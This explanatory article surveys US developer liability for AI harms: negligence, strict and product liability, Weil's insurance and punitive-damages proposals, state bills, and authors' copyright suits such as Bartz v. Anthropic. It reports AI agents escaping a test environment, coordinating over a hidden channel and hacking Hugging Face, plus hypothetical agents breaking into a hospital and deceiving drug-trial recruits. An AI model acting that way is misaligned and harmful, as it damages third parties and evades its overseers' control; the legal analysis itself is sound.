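# Developer liability as shared ground for creators, unions and catastrophic-risk advocates

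## What developer liability is and who is asking for it

Developer liability is the legal responsibility of a company that builds or trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model for harm that the model, or the making of it, does to other people. In the United States it rests mainly on tort law, which lets people injured by a civil wrong sue for money or a court order. State judges made most of tort law case by case, and it applies to a new technology from the start unless a legislature says otherwise. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that no US statute protects software as such from tort suits. Copyright holders can also sue under federal law over the books, pictures and recordings that developers copy to train their models.

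Suits of both kinds are now common. In its July 2026 post *Hugging Face open source AI platform dragged into AI copyright wars*, the litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 125 suits against AI companies to date. In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced 13 new complaints in two days, most of them about physical harm or the risk of it. Three groups that seldom work together want courts to hold developers liable: creators whose work was used for training without a licence, unions whose members risk being replaced or copied, and people who fear catastrophic AI failures.

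A developer is the company that builds or trains an AI model. A deployer is a company or person that uses an AI system or offers it to others, such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its website. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. A deployer that substantially modifies the system, or intentionally uses it contrary to its intended use, is liable as a developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*.

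Claimants often sue the developer even when someone else gave the instruction. In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, a woman alleges that a chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. She sued the company behind the chatbot and none of the users, according to the National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

### What a claimant has to prove

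A tort claimant has to establish a duty or a right, causation, and a harm that courts will remedy, plus a breach if the rule requires fault. The claim normally fails if any one of these is missing.

A duty of care is easy to establish in an ordinary accident. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. This duty is owed to anyone an activity foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract. It is harder to establish when a third person causes the injury. A woman sued OpenAI in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company replied that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not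 Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A copyright owner, by contrast, has an exclusive right to copy the work and does not have to show that the copier was careless.

Breach means falling short of the standard the duty sets. Courts look at what comparable companies do, expert opinion and safety statutes. If a developer skips a precaution that most of its competitors take, the claimant has good evidence of breach.

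To prove causation, a plaintiff must show a chain from the developer's choice, through the model's behaviour, to the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved or whose system it was. A criminal's misuse can also break the chain if the developer could not have foreseen it, though companies that publish warnings about misuse will find it hard to argue that they couldn't. Under a 2025 California law, AB 316, a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but the hospital, author or patient who sues must still prove the rest of the claim.

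Courts also limit which kinds of harm qualify for compensation. Bodily injury and property damage qualify, but lost money or distress without either qualifies only in narrow circumstances. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan gives the example of a careless developer who releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. Ramakrishnan concludes that the customer can't recover from anyone under existing negligence doctrine. Lawyers call this kind of harm pure economic loss, and a worker who loses wages to automation faces the same obstacle.

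### One accident under three rules

Suppose a debt-collection firm uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks without supervision. The agent runs on a developer's model. The firm tells it to get overdue billing records from a hospital. The agent finds the hospital's system locked, breaks in through a software flaw, and damages 400 computers beyond repair. Nobody told it to break in. The hospital may well sue the debt-collection firm, which is the deployer, but in this example it also sues the developer.

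| Rule | What the hospital has to prove, besides causation and damage | How the developer can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, say by never testing whether the model breaks into systems | It tested and safeguarded the model as a reasonable company would |
| Strict liability | The developer was engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity, however carefully | The activity is not of that kind, or the model had left its control |
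| Product liability | The agent was a product, with a defective design, a production fault or a missing warning | Software is a service, or the design was reasonably safe |

In Ramakrishnan's reading of the case law, negligence is the only one of these that clearly applies to AI developers today. But the developer holds the evidence of carelessness, and obtaining it would cost the hospital money. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, so the hospital could use the break-in itself to show it. Judges would have to adopt this proposal first, so the hospital could not count on it.

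Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove that the developer was careless. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from a dynamite blast. The tiger's owner and the blaster must pay for the harm even if they took reasonable precautions. Supporters of strict liability expect developers to prevent more accidents if they have to pay for every one. It is doubtful that a court would treat AI development this way. Judges consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does, and van der Merwe and colleagues find them quite hesitant to extend strict liability to new activities. Judges also tend not to apply it to makers of dangerous things once those things have left the maker's hands, as in the hospital's case.

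Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Catherine Sharkey (2024) considers this an advantage because developers' practices are often opaque. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability, which lawyers sometimes call "strict", as a mixture of tests that ignore fault and tests that resemble negligence, with the mixture varying by state.

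The hospital would first have to persuade the court that an AI agent is a product, and Ramakrishnan finds no state court that has clearly settled whether software is one. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a product claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies after a teenager's suicide. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that the court treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The company later settled, so no jury tested the theory. The European Union's revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until December 2026 to write that into national law, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026).

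A claimant can sue under more than one rule. The woman in *St. Clair* pleaded strict product liability for design, manufacture and failure to warn, along with negligence, public nuisance and several other claims.

### Who can sue, and for what

Something close to the hospital accident happened in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents communicated over a hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack, according to a complaint described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had given a related example of careless development, in which researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer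 worm that escapes the test environment and damages machines worldwide. The developer in their example may be liable in negligence. Product liability would fit the Hugging Face break-in badly because OpenAI was testing the agents internally and had not sold them, and Ramakrishnan points out that product doctrine does not cover that kind of use.

A statute creates a private right of action when it lets injured people sue for themselves, without waiting for an official to act. Hugging Face was hacked, but it is not a party to the suit that Constantin describes. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, brought the suit in September 2026 under California's Unfair Competition Law. To show that it had a stake, LASST argued that the hack had forced it to divert staff and money. It did not ask for damages, but for an injunction, a court order barring OpenAI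 and its agents from entering computers without authorisation. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) that such an order could push the whole industry to change how it develops models. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

State attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the same hack. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta is suing for public nuisance, an old tort for conduct that endangers the community at large. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up the profits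 from the practices he calls risky. An OpenAI spokesman responded that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight suits filed against the company in October 2026 by state attorneys general, four by or for individuals, and one proposed class action over children's data, in which a few named people sue for many others with the same complaint. The attorneys general mostly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety. This avoids some of the difficulties of an accident case, because the wrong they allege is what the company told people.

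Damages take several forms. Compensatory damages repay the claimant's loss, here the price of 400 computers. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter serious misconduct. Statutory damages are set in advance by statute, so the claimant doesn't have to prove the size of the loss, which matters a great deal when the claimant's book was one of millions used to train a model. In a class complaint hosted by Law360, a group of YouTube creators seeks statutory damages, an injunction and restitution over AI training.

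### The three groups

Creators are the writers, artists, musicians and performers whose work developers used. The Authors Guild, a professional body for writers, sued OpenAI together with a group of novelists. Knowing Machines' *Authors Guild v. OpenAI* reports that the complaint emphasized the threat to authors' livelihoods as well as the copying. The Concept Art Association represents artists who design characters and scenes for films and games. Both groups object that a developer takes a person's work without asking or paying, then sells a machine that competes with that person.

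Companies also own copyrights, and their interests differ from those of the people who made the work. Film studios, record labels and publishers hold large catalogues, often because a creator signed the rights over or made the work as an employee. A smaller example is EVOX Productions, which is suing several AI companies over its photographs of cars. A studio can win damages or sign a licence without sharing the money with the screenwriter, and it can use the licensed model to hire fewer screenwriters. "Rights holders" covers both creators and companies, so a law that helps rights holders may do little for creators.

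The AFL-CIO is the main federation of American unions, and the Teamsters represent drivers and warehouse workers, among others. Both fear that employers will use AI to replace their members or weaken their position at work. SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors, broadcasters and voice performers, is both a union and a creators' group. Its members can lose a job to a synthetic performer that a developer made from recordings of their faces and voices.

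Catastrophic-risk advocates worry about mass harm from advanced AI, such as an engineered pandemic, an attack on power grids, or systems that escape human control. LASST says it focuses primarily on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, and Encode, which began as a youth campaign on AI policy, work on the same dangers. Their interests sometimes overlap with those of creators. For example, LASST filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups defending a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

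All three groups ask for liability, but for different wrongs. The hospital's wrecked computers are a small example of the catastrophic-risk advocates' case, in which a stranger suffers physical damage and the question is whether the developer took enough care. A novelist whose books helped train the agent's model has a copyright claim if the copying was unlawful, even if the agent never touched a hospital. A billing clerk whose job the agent took over by working exactly as the developer intended may have lost the most of anyone, but has no copyright or damaged property to sue over.

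Legal scholars already treat some of these harms separately. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to draft principles for courts and legislatures, covers bodily injury and property damage and leaves copyright to separate work. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) proposes different rules for different AI harms and leaves open whether tort law can manage that.

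At least one lawsuit has tried to combine economic, cultural and physical harms. In *Hunt v. OpenAI*, an AI safety advocate in Hawaii asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) lists all three kinds of alleged harm. Hunt's essay in Scientific American, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, warns of disruption to professional jobs and of AI systems that misappropriate Hawaiian cultural knowledge. The suit made claims for public nuisance, breach of the public trust, defective design, failure to warn and negligent design, but none for copyright infringement or lost wages.

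## How liability is meant to reduce catastrophic risk

Catastrophic-risk advocates want liability mainly to prevent accidents. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models do to strangers has a financial reason to test them for longer, delay a release or drop a risky project. Without liability, the developer and its customers get most of the benefit of a more capable model, while other people bear most of the risk. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, calls it the core policy problem of advanced AI.

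Weil thinks a tax, the usual remedy for pollution, would suit AI badly, although he once campaigned for carbon taxes. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he explains that a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Nobody can measure that difference reliably before release, but an injured person can often trace the injury to a particular system and sue the company behind it. Liability also spares legislators from having to specify how to make AI safe, which Weil doubts anyone knows yet, and leaves the developer to work it out because the developer pays for getting it wrong.

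### What negligence leaves out

Negligence law already provides some of this incentive. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote the test for carelessness as a formula. A company should take a precaution if the cost of the precaution (B, for burden) is less than the probability of the accident (P) times the size of the loss (L).

For example, if a developer is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident, the expected loss (P times L) is $10 million. The developer is negligent if it skips a testing programme that would remove the risk for $6 million. If the programme would cost $15 million, the developer can skip it and owe nothing when the accident happens.

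In practice, the claimant has to name the precaution the developer should have taken. Weil expects this to be very hard while nobody knows how to build a reliably safe system. A claimant could easily name a safeguard that every rival used, but Weil doesn't think such cases would reduce the risk by much.

Negligence also ignores how much of a risky activity a company does. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, separates the care people take from their level of activity. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) illustrates the difference with driving, where care is how cautiously someone drives each mile and activity is how many miles they drive. Courts normally judge only the care. Weil points out that when a driver hits a pedestrian, nobody asks whether the trip was worth the danger, or whether a person travelling alone needed such a heavy car. A court is just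 as unlikely to ask whether a developer should have built a large language model at all, when a narrower system for science and engineering might have been enough.

Under negligence, a company that meets the standard of care has no legal reason to deploy less. Suppose each new deployment of an AI agent earns the developer $400,000 but leaves strangers with $1 million of expected harm, even after every reasonable precaution. The developer goes ahead, because it isn't liable for harm that occurs despite reasonable care. Under strict liability it would pay for that harm and lose an average of $600,000 per deployment, so it doesn't deploy the agent.

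Strict liability gives a company too little reason to prevent accidents it couldn't pay for, a problem Shavell analysed in a 1986 article on judgment-proof companies. A start-up worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, so it treats a $10 billion accident as a $1 billion one. Spending $8 million to cut the chance of that accident from 1% to 0.5% would save society $50 million on average. Under strict liability it would save the start-up only $5 million, so the start-up wouldn't do it. Under negligence, the start-up would take the precaution, because doing so would free it from liability altogether, which is worth $10 million to it. If the start-up were worth half as much, that benefit would fall to $5 million, and it would skip the precaution under negligence too.

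How far this applies to real developers depends on the size of the accident. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. He judges that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, while smaller start-ups would probably go bankrupt. The survival of OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on whether their investors put in more money or pulled out. These judgements rest on company finances from mid-2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have grown enormously since. None of these developers could pay for a disaster costing trillions of dollars.

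### Weil's proposal

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes to remedy these gaps by combining strict liability, compulsory insurance and an unusual kind of punitive damages. Weil was still arguing for this approach in a 2026 Harvard Law School talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

Strict liability addresses both the problem of proof and the level of activity. Weil proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. He considers this a modest step for judges, since the doctrine already exists, but he doesn't expect them to take it unprompted. A state legislature could instead impose strict liability by statute.

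Insurance deals with developers that can't pay or don't believe in the danger. A company would need liability cover before it trained or deployed an advanced system, and the required amount would rise with the system's dangerous capabilities. Weil suggests a regulator could estimate the worst harm a system might do and set the cover accordingly. The developer could then deploy if it found an insurer whose policy it could afford, or if investors put up enough capital to take the insurer's place. When Weil gave the interview, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, rejected the idea that AI threatens human survival. A company led by people who think that way won't set money aside for a catastrophe, but it would still have to satisfy an insurer that wants to avoid large payouts.

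An insurance requirement can stop an activity altogether. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that nearly all major oil terminals refuse tankers without liability insurance, and that Iran's exports plummeted when ships carrying its oil lost access to it. Weil sees this effect as part of the purpose, arguing that a developer that can't persuade anyone to insure its system shouldn't deploy it.

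Neither measure helps with a disaster so large that nobody could pay for it. After human extinction, there would be no courts and nobody to sue. A smaller disaster could still stop the legal system from working, or bankrupt both the developer and its insurer. Weil would use punitive damages to charge developers for these risks in advance. If a system causes a smaller accident in a way that suggests the outcome could have been much worse, the developer would pay for the accident and also for the disaster it risked.

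The model in the earlier example, with a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident, could also have a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. For scale, Trout estimates that the entire US property and casualty insurance industry has about $1.1 trillion in spare capital.

| Event | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | What the developer expects to pay without punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
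| Accident | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| Disaster | 1 in 100,000 | $10 trillion | $100 million | Almost nothing |

The developer carries $10 million of a $110 million risk. To make the developer carry the other $100 million, a court would add punitive damages if the accident happened. Because the accident has only a 1% chance of happening, the punitive award has to be 100 times that amount, or $10 billion. Before release, the developer faces a 1% chance of paying $11 billion, an expected cost of $110 million. If the $15 million testing programme would remove both risks, the developer now has good reason to run it.

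In Weil's example, an AI system has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug, can't find enough willing people, and deceives or coerces some into joining. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Split among the hundred patients, that gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

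This award is too small for its purpose, unless the trial was almost certain to go wrong. If the developer had expected only a 1% chance of these injuries, it would have expected to pay $20 million in punitive damages for a $2 billion risk. Weil's general formula can correct for this. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives a claimant's punitive damages, S, as:

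S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. CP is the claimant's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct could have been expected to cause. In the worked example, N is $100 million, CP is $1 billion and CT is $10 million (1% of $1 billion), so the award, S, is $10 billion. But Weil also writes that estimating CT mostly means adding up the harm the system has actually done. That would make CT $1 billion and the award only $100 million. A legislature that adopted the formula would have to specify whether CT measures expected or actual harm.

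The last term expresses Weil's main condition, that precautions against the accident must also reduce the risk of the disaster. EP compares the reduction in disaster risk with the reduction in this claimant's expected injury. If a precaution that halves the expected injury also halves the risk of disaster, EP is 1. If it cuts the risk of disaster by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average across all the compensable injuries the system might cause. Deception in a drug trial would score highly, because a developer that stopped its system from deceiving people would make it safer everywhere. Merely blocking the system from recruiting patients, however, would prevent the lawsuit without removing the tendency to deceive.

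Weil would also change how US courts set damages for a death, and would divert part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. The courts don't count what the person's life was worth to that person, so those who cause fatal accidents pay too little. With the fund, patients in the drug trial wouldn't necessarily keep the whole $20 million.

### Whether insurers can do the job

The insurance industry isn't ready for this role. Trout finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurance also weakens the incentive it is supposed to support, since an insured company has less to lose from an accident. It improves safety only if the insurer makes up for that by inspecting its clients, setting conditions and charging careless companies more.

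Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would make AI developers safer, because cyber insurers largely failed to improve their clients' security. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had little data, and a wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 caught them by surprise. Insurers judged clients' security by questionnaire and set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers that asked harder questions risked losing customers to competitors. The lawyers whom insurers supplied to manage the response to an attack sometimes avoided recording security failings in case someone sued. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI and prefer California's SB 53, the disclosure law that followed the vetoed SB 1047, because mandatory reports would build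 up the missing data.

Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks the failure depends on how the market is organised. He would require the few largest developers to buy insurance that covers only catastrophes, preferably from a single mutual insurer that they own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer. With one insurer, clients couldn't shop around for the least intrusive inspection. An insurer would still have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

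He also thinks insurance could correct problems other than a developer's inability to pay. Developers are racing for market share, and each has reason to underspend on safety research that its rivals can copy. Their founders tend to be overconfident. He finds that these problems distort safety decisions at the largest companies more than their limited assets do.

There are several proposals for finding more money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also favours a mutual, and considers catastrophe bonds, whose buyers take on part of the risk in return for interest. The bonds would be hard to sell because developers know far more about their systems than investors do. Benjamin Gil Friedman has proposed making rival developers jointly liable for whatever a bankrupt developer can't pay. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that each company would then gain by sharing safety tools with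 the others, since any of them might have to pay for a competitor's disaster. Friedman's Lawfare article adds that regulators can't keep pace, since a safety rule for models above a certain size goes out of date once smaller models become dangerous.

Government could also act as the insurer. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes charging developers a fee for each large training run, based on a regular survey of experts about the chance of various disasters. A careful developer would pay less straight away, before any accident or trial. Trout wants the fee to follow the risk because earlier schemes priced risk crudely. The US government once charged nuclear plants for similar protection according to their maximum power output, so an operator paid no less for running a plant more safely.

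Weil objects to the nuclear model for a different reason. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires plant operators to carry insurance but caps what they owe, and the public bears the rest. Weil argues that this arrangement makes sense for compensating victims of an industry that regulators know how to make safe. He thinks AI developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes because nobody yet knows how to prevent them.

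### The bills

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. One, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would declare developing, training and releasing the most powerful models an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill covers general-purpose models from companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers.

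The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims can't prove carelessness when only the developer has access to the evidence. The bill solves that problem, but only for very large accidents. It would give the hospital with 400 ruined computers nothing, and even the $1 billion accident in the worked example would fall just short of the threshold if all the damage was to property. The bill also doesn't require insurance or provide for punitive damages. A developer would still have little reason to fear a disaster that caused far more damage than it could pay for, which is the gap Weil designed his proposal to fill.

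The companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would cover smaller accidents. It would treat advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, so the hospital would not have to argue that software is a product, but it would still have to prove a defect. The court would consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the system in time, how well the developer tested it, and what protection it had against misuse. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. This is closer to negligence than to Weil's strict liability, but it would make carelessness much easier to prove.

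Rhode Island legislators have come closest to Weil's version of strict liability. Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) quotes his endorsement of their first attempt as "balanced" and "innovation-friendly". The House text, Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), applied to large models and covered injuries to people who weren't using them.

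The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill the next year, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), dropped both limits. Its central test is whether the system did something that would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime if a competent adult had done it. If so, the developer is liable, however careful it was, unless the user or someone who modified the system intended the result or was careless. The hospital would have a good case under this rule, because a human bill collector who broke into its computers would be committing a crime and the debt-collection firm never asked for a break-in.

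The bill would also have given developers some protection from liability in return. A developer could have defeated a claim under the bill by showing that its system met the standard of care expected of a human doing the same job. That defence would also have covered claims under existing law, including a claim that the developer had been careless in testing. *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that the bill failed.

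The Legal Priorities Project, a research group on law and long-term risks, now operates as the Institute for Law & AI. It has published both Weil's case for liability and Schwarcz and Wolff's case against relying on it.

### Objections

Weil's punitive damages conflict with existing law. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and no US court has based them on a disaster that didn't happen. The Constitution also limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that it would uphold few awards of ten or more times the compensation. The award in the worked example is ten times the compensation, and the one in Weil's drug trial example is 200 times. In 1998 Shavell and another economist, A. Mitchell Polinsky, argued for setting punitive damages by what deterrence requires, whether or not the defendant was malicious, but courts haven't adopted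 their approach. Weil admits that judges are unlikely to adopt his either. He relies instead on legislatures, which can remove the requirement of malice and give companies clear notice of what they might owe, although the Supreme Court could still strike the awards down.

The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening, or at least being likely. Weil replies that developers only have to expect them. If the threat of a punitive award works, developers take enough care that no court ever makes one. But the rarer the accident, the larger the award has to be. If the accident in the worked example had a 0.01% chance instead of 1%, the punitive award would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. Developers might also learn to prevent the embarrassing small failures without reducing the underlying danger. Weil concedes both points and says other policies would have to cover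 disasters that give no warning.

The jury would also have to estimate the risk as it should have looked to the developer before release. Putting the chance of disaster at one in a million instead of one in 100,000 would cut the award from $10 billion to $1 billion, and experts disagree by more than a factor of ten. Weil would have both sides call experts, and he hopes researchers will develop tests of what a model can do and how likely it is to do it. Juries could be inaccurate under his proposal as long as they didn't err consistently in one direction. He adds that regulators have to guess at the same probabilities earlier, before any system has failed.

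Trout disagrees because he expects such awards to vary so much that a developer might gain more by spending on good lawyers than on safety research. Weil's reply also leaves out the limit on what companies can pay. If one jury sets the award ten times too low, the developer keeps the difference, but if another sets it ten times too high, the developer goes bankrupt and never pays the excess. On average, then, the developer pays too little. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a fixed formula based on a checklist of danger signs, which would make awards more predictable. Weil finds Hanson's formula arbitrary but would welcome a better one, written into a statute.

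A line of court cases could take years to establish any of this, while the technology changes every few months. Weil agrees, and this is one of his reasons for wanting legislation. With a statute, developers could know before the first accident what they would owe.

The technology industry's main complaint is that strict liability would discourage useful work. TechNet (2026), which represents about 100 companies, opposed the Rhode Island bill, arguing partly that a developer who pays regardless of care has no incentive to be careful. This economic reasoning is wrong, because a developer that pays for every accident saves money by preventing them. TechNet has a stronger objection in the case of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Someone who released one for research could be strictly liable for an injury that came from a stranger's use of it, provided the stranger wasn't careless.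 The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm would reduce this problem by exempting universities and small developers, but it would hold a large developer responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after it released an open model.

Weil answers that strict liability discourages only the projects whose risks outweigh their benefits. This assumes that the developer captures most of the benefit, and a developer whose model helps other people cure diseases may not. Weil would rather pay for those wider benefits with grants and prizes than by excusing developers from paying for accidents. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could make it dramatically more expensive for potential victims to insure against injury, and that they end up worse off unless the gain in safety outweighs the added expense.

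Developer liability does not cover some dangers. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) lists election interference and other harms too diffuse for a lawsuit. It also describes a company publishing research that helps its rivals catch up, so that the leaders rush and one of them causes a disaster. No court would hold the first company responsible. Developers may also move abroad, where an American judgment is hard to enforce, and governments that build or take over AI systems are often immune from suit. Even where governments can be sued, Weil expects officials to care more about politics than about damages.

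## What liability offers creators whose work was used in training

Creators have a stronger legal position than people hurt in accidents. Copyright infringement already works much like strict liability, and owners can recover for pure economic loss. Most of the court disputes are over fair use, the US defence that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Creators also struggle to prove which works a developer copied, and even when they can prove it, an unregistered work may not be worth suing over.

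### The steps of a claim

Suppose a novelist suspects that a developer trained a model on three of her books. To sue, she first has to own the copyright. Novelists usually do, but a screenwriter on a studio's payroll usually doesn't.

She must also have registered the books with the US Copyright Office. Copyright exists as soon as an author writes the words down, but the owner of an American work can't sue until it is registered. To get statutory damages, the owner must have registered before the copying began or within three months of publication. If the novelist registered too late, she can still claim her actual losses and whatever part of the developer's profits came from her books. Her three novels are among millions of works, so that part would be tiny and probably impossible to calculate.

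Next she has to prove copying. Training on a text requires downloading and storing it, so she doesn't need to show that the model can reproduce her prose. But she must show that the developer had her books, and only the developer has the full list. In a suit against Meta, which develops the Llama models, the plaintiffs pointed out that the company had disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge found it "rather fanciful" that Meta had used so few, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Bills that would make developers disclose their training data are meant to fix this.

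The developer can then plead fair use. The Copyright Act requires courts to consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. When considering purpose, courts ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it does something new with the work instead of substituting for it. A standard example is a search engine that copies web pages so that people can find them, and developers say that training is similar. If the defence succeeds, the novelist gets nothing, even if the developer clearly copied the work.

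If it fails, she can choose statutory damages. The court or jury picks a sum between $750 and $30,000 for each work, but can go up to $150,000 if the developer infringed wilfully, or down to $200 if the developer had no reason to think it was infringing. The number of copies doesn't affect the sum. Her three novels would bring between $2,250 and $90,000 in an ordinary case, and up to $450,000 if the infringement was wilful. Few lawyers would sue a large AI company for the lower sums, which is why so many creators sue as a class.

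### Bartz v. Anthropic

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that AI companies can train on books they have legally bought, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also had a central library of pirated books, downloaded from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup analysed this library separately from the training, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains, and refused to excuse it as fair use.

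Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion in August 2025, as it was heading for trial. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and explained her reasons in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, four times the ordinary minimum for statutory damages.

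| Sum per work | When a court can award it | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | The developer had no reason to think it was infringing | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,000 | The settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Some class members objected that $3,000 was too little when the law allows up to $150,000. Martínez-Olguín answered that they might have lost at trial, and that a multibillion-dollar verdict might not have survived, since courts have questioned whether such large awards to a class satisfy due process. Anthropic had also asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, to review the decision to let the authors sue as a class. Her answer is reasonable, but it means the $150,000 maximum is not much of a threat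 in a case this big.

Authors won't receive the whole $3,000. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* reports that the judge awarded the class's lawyers about $101.56 million, or 6.8% of the fund. The lawyers had first asked for $300 million. About $2,900 per work remains before other costs, and the author and publisher divide it by contract or by a default split. An author who shares equally with a publisher would get about $1,450 per book. By April 2026, claims covered 91.3% of the works, and the parties plan to redistribute any leftover money among class members.

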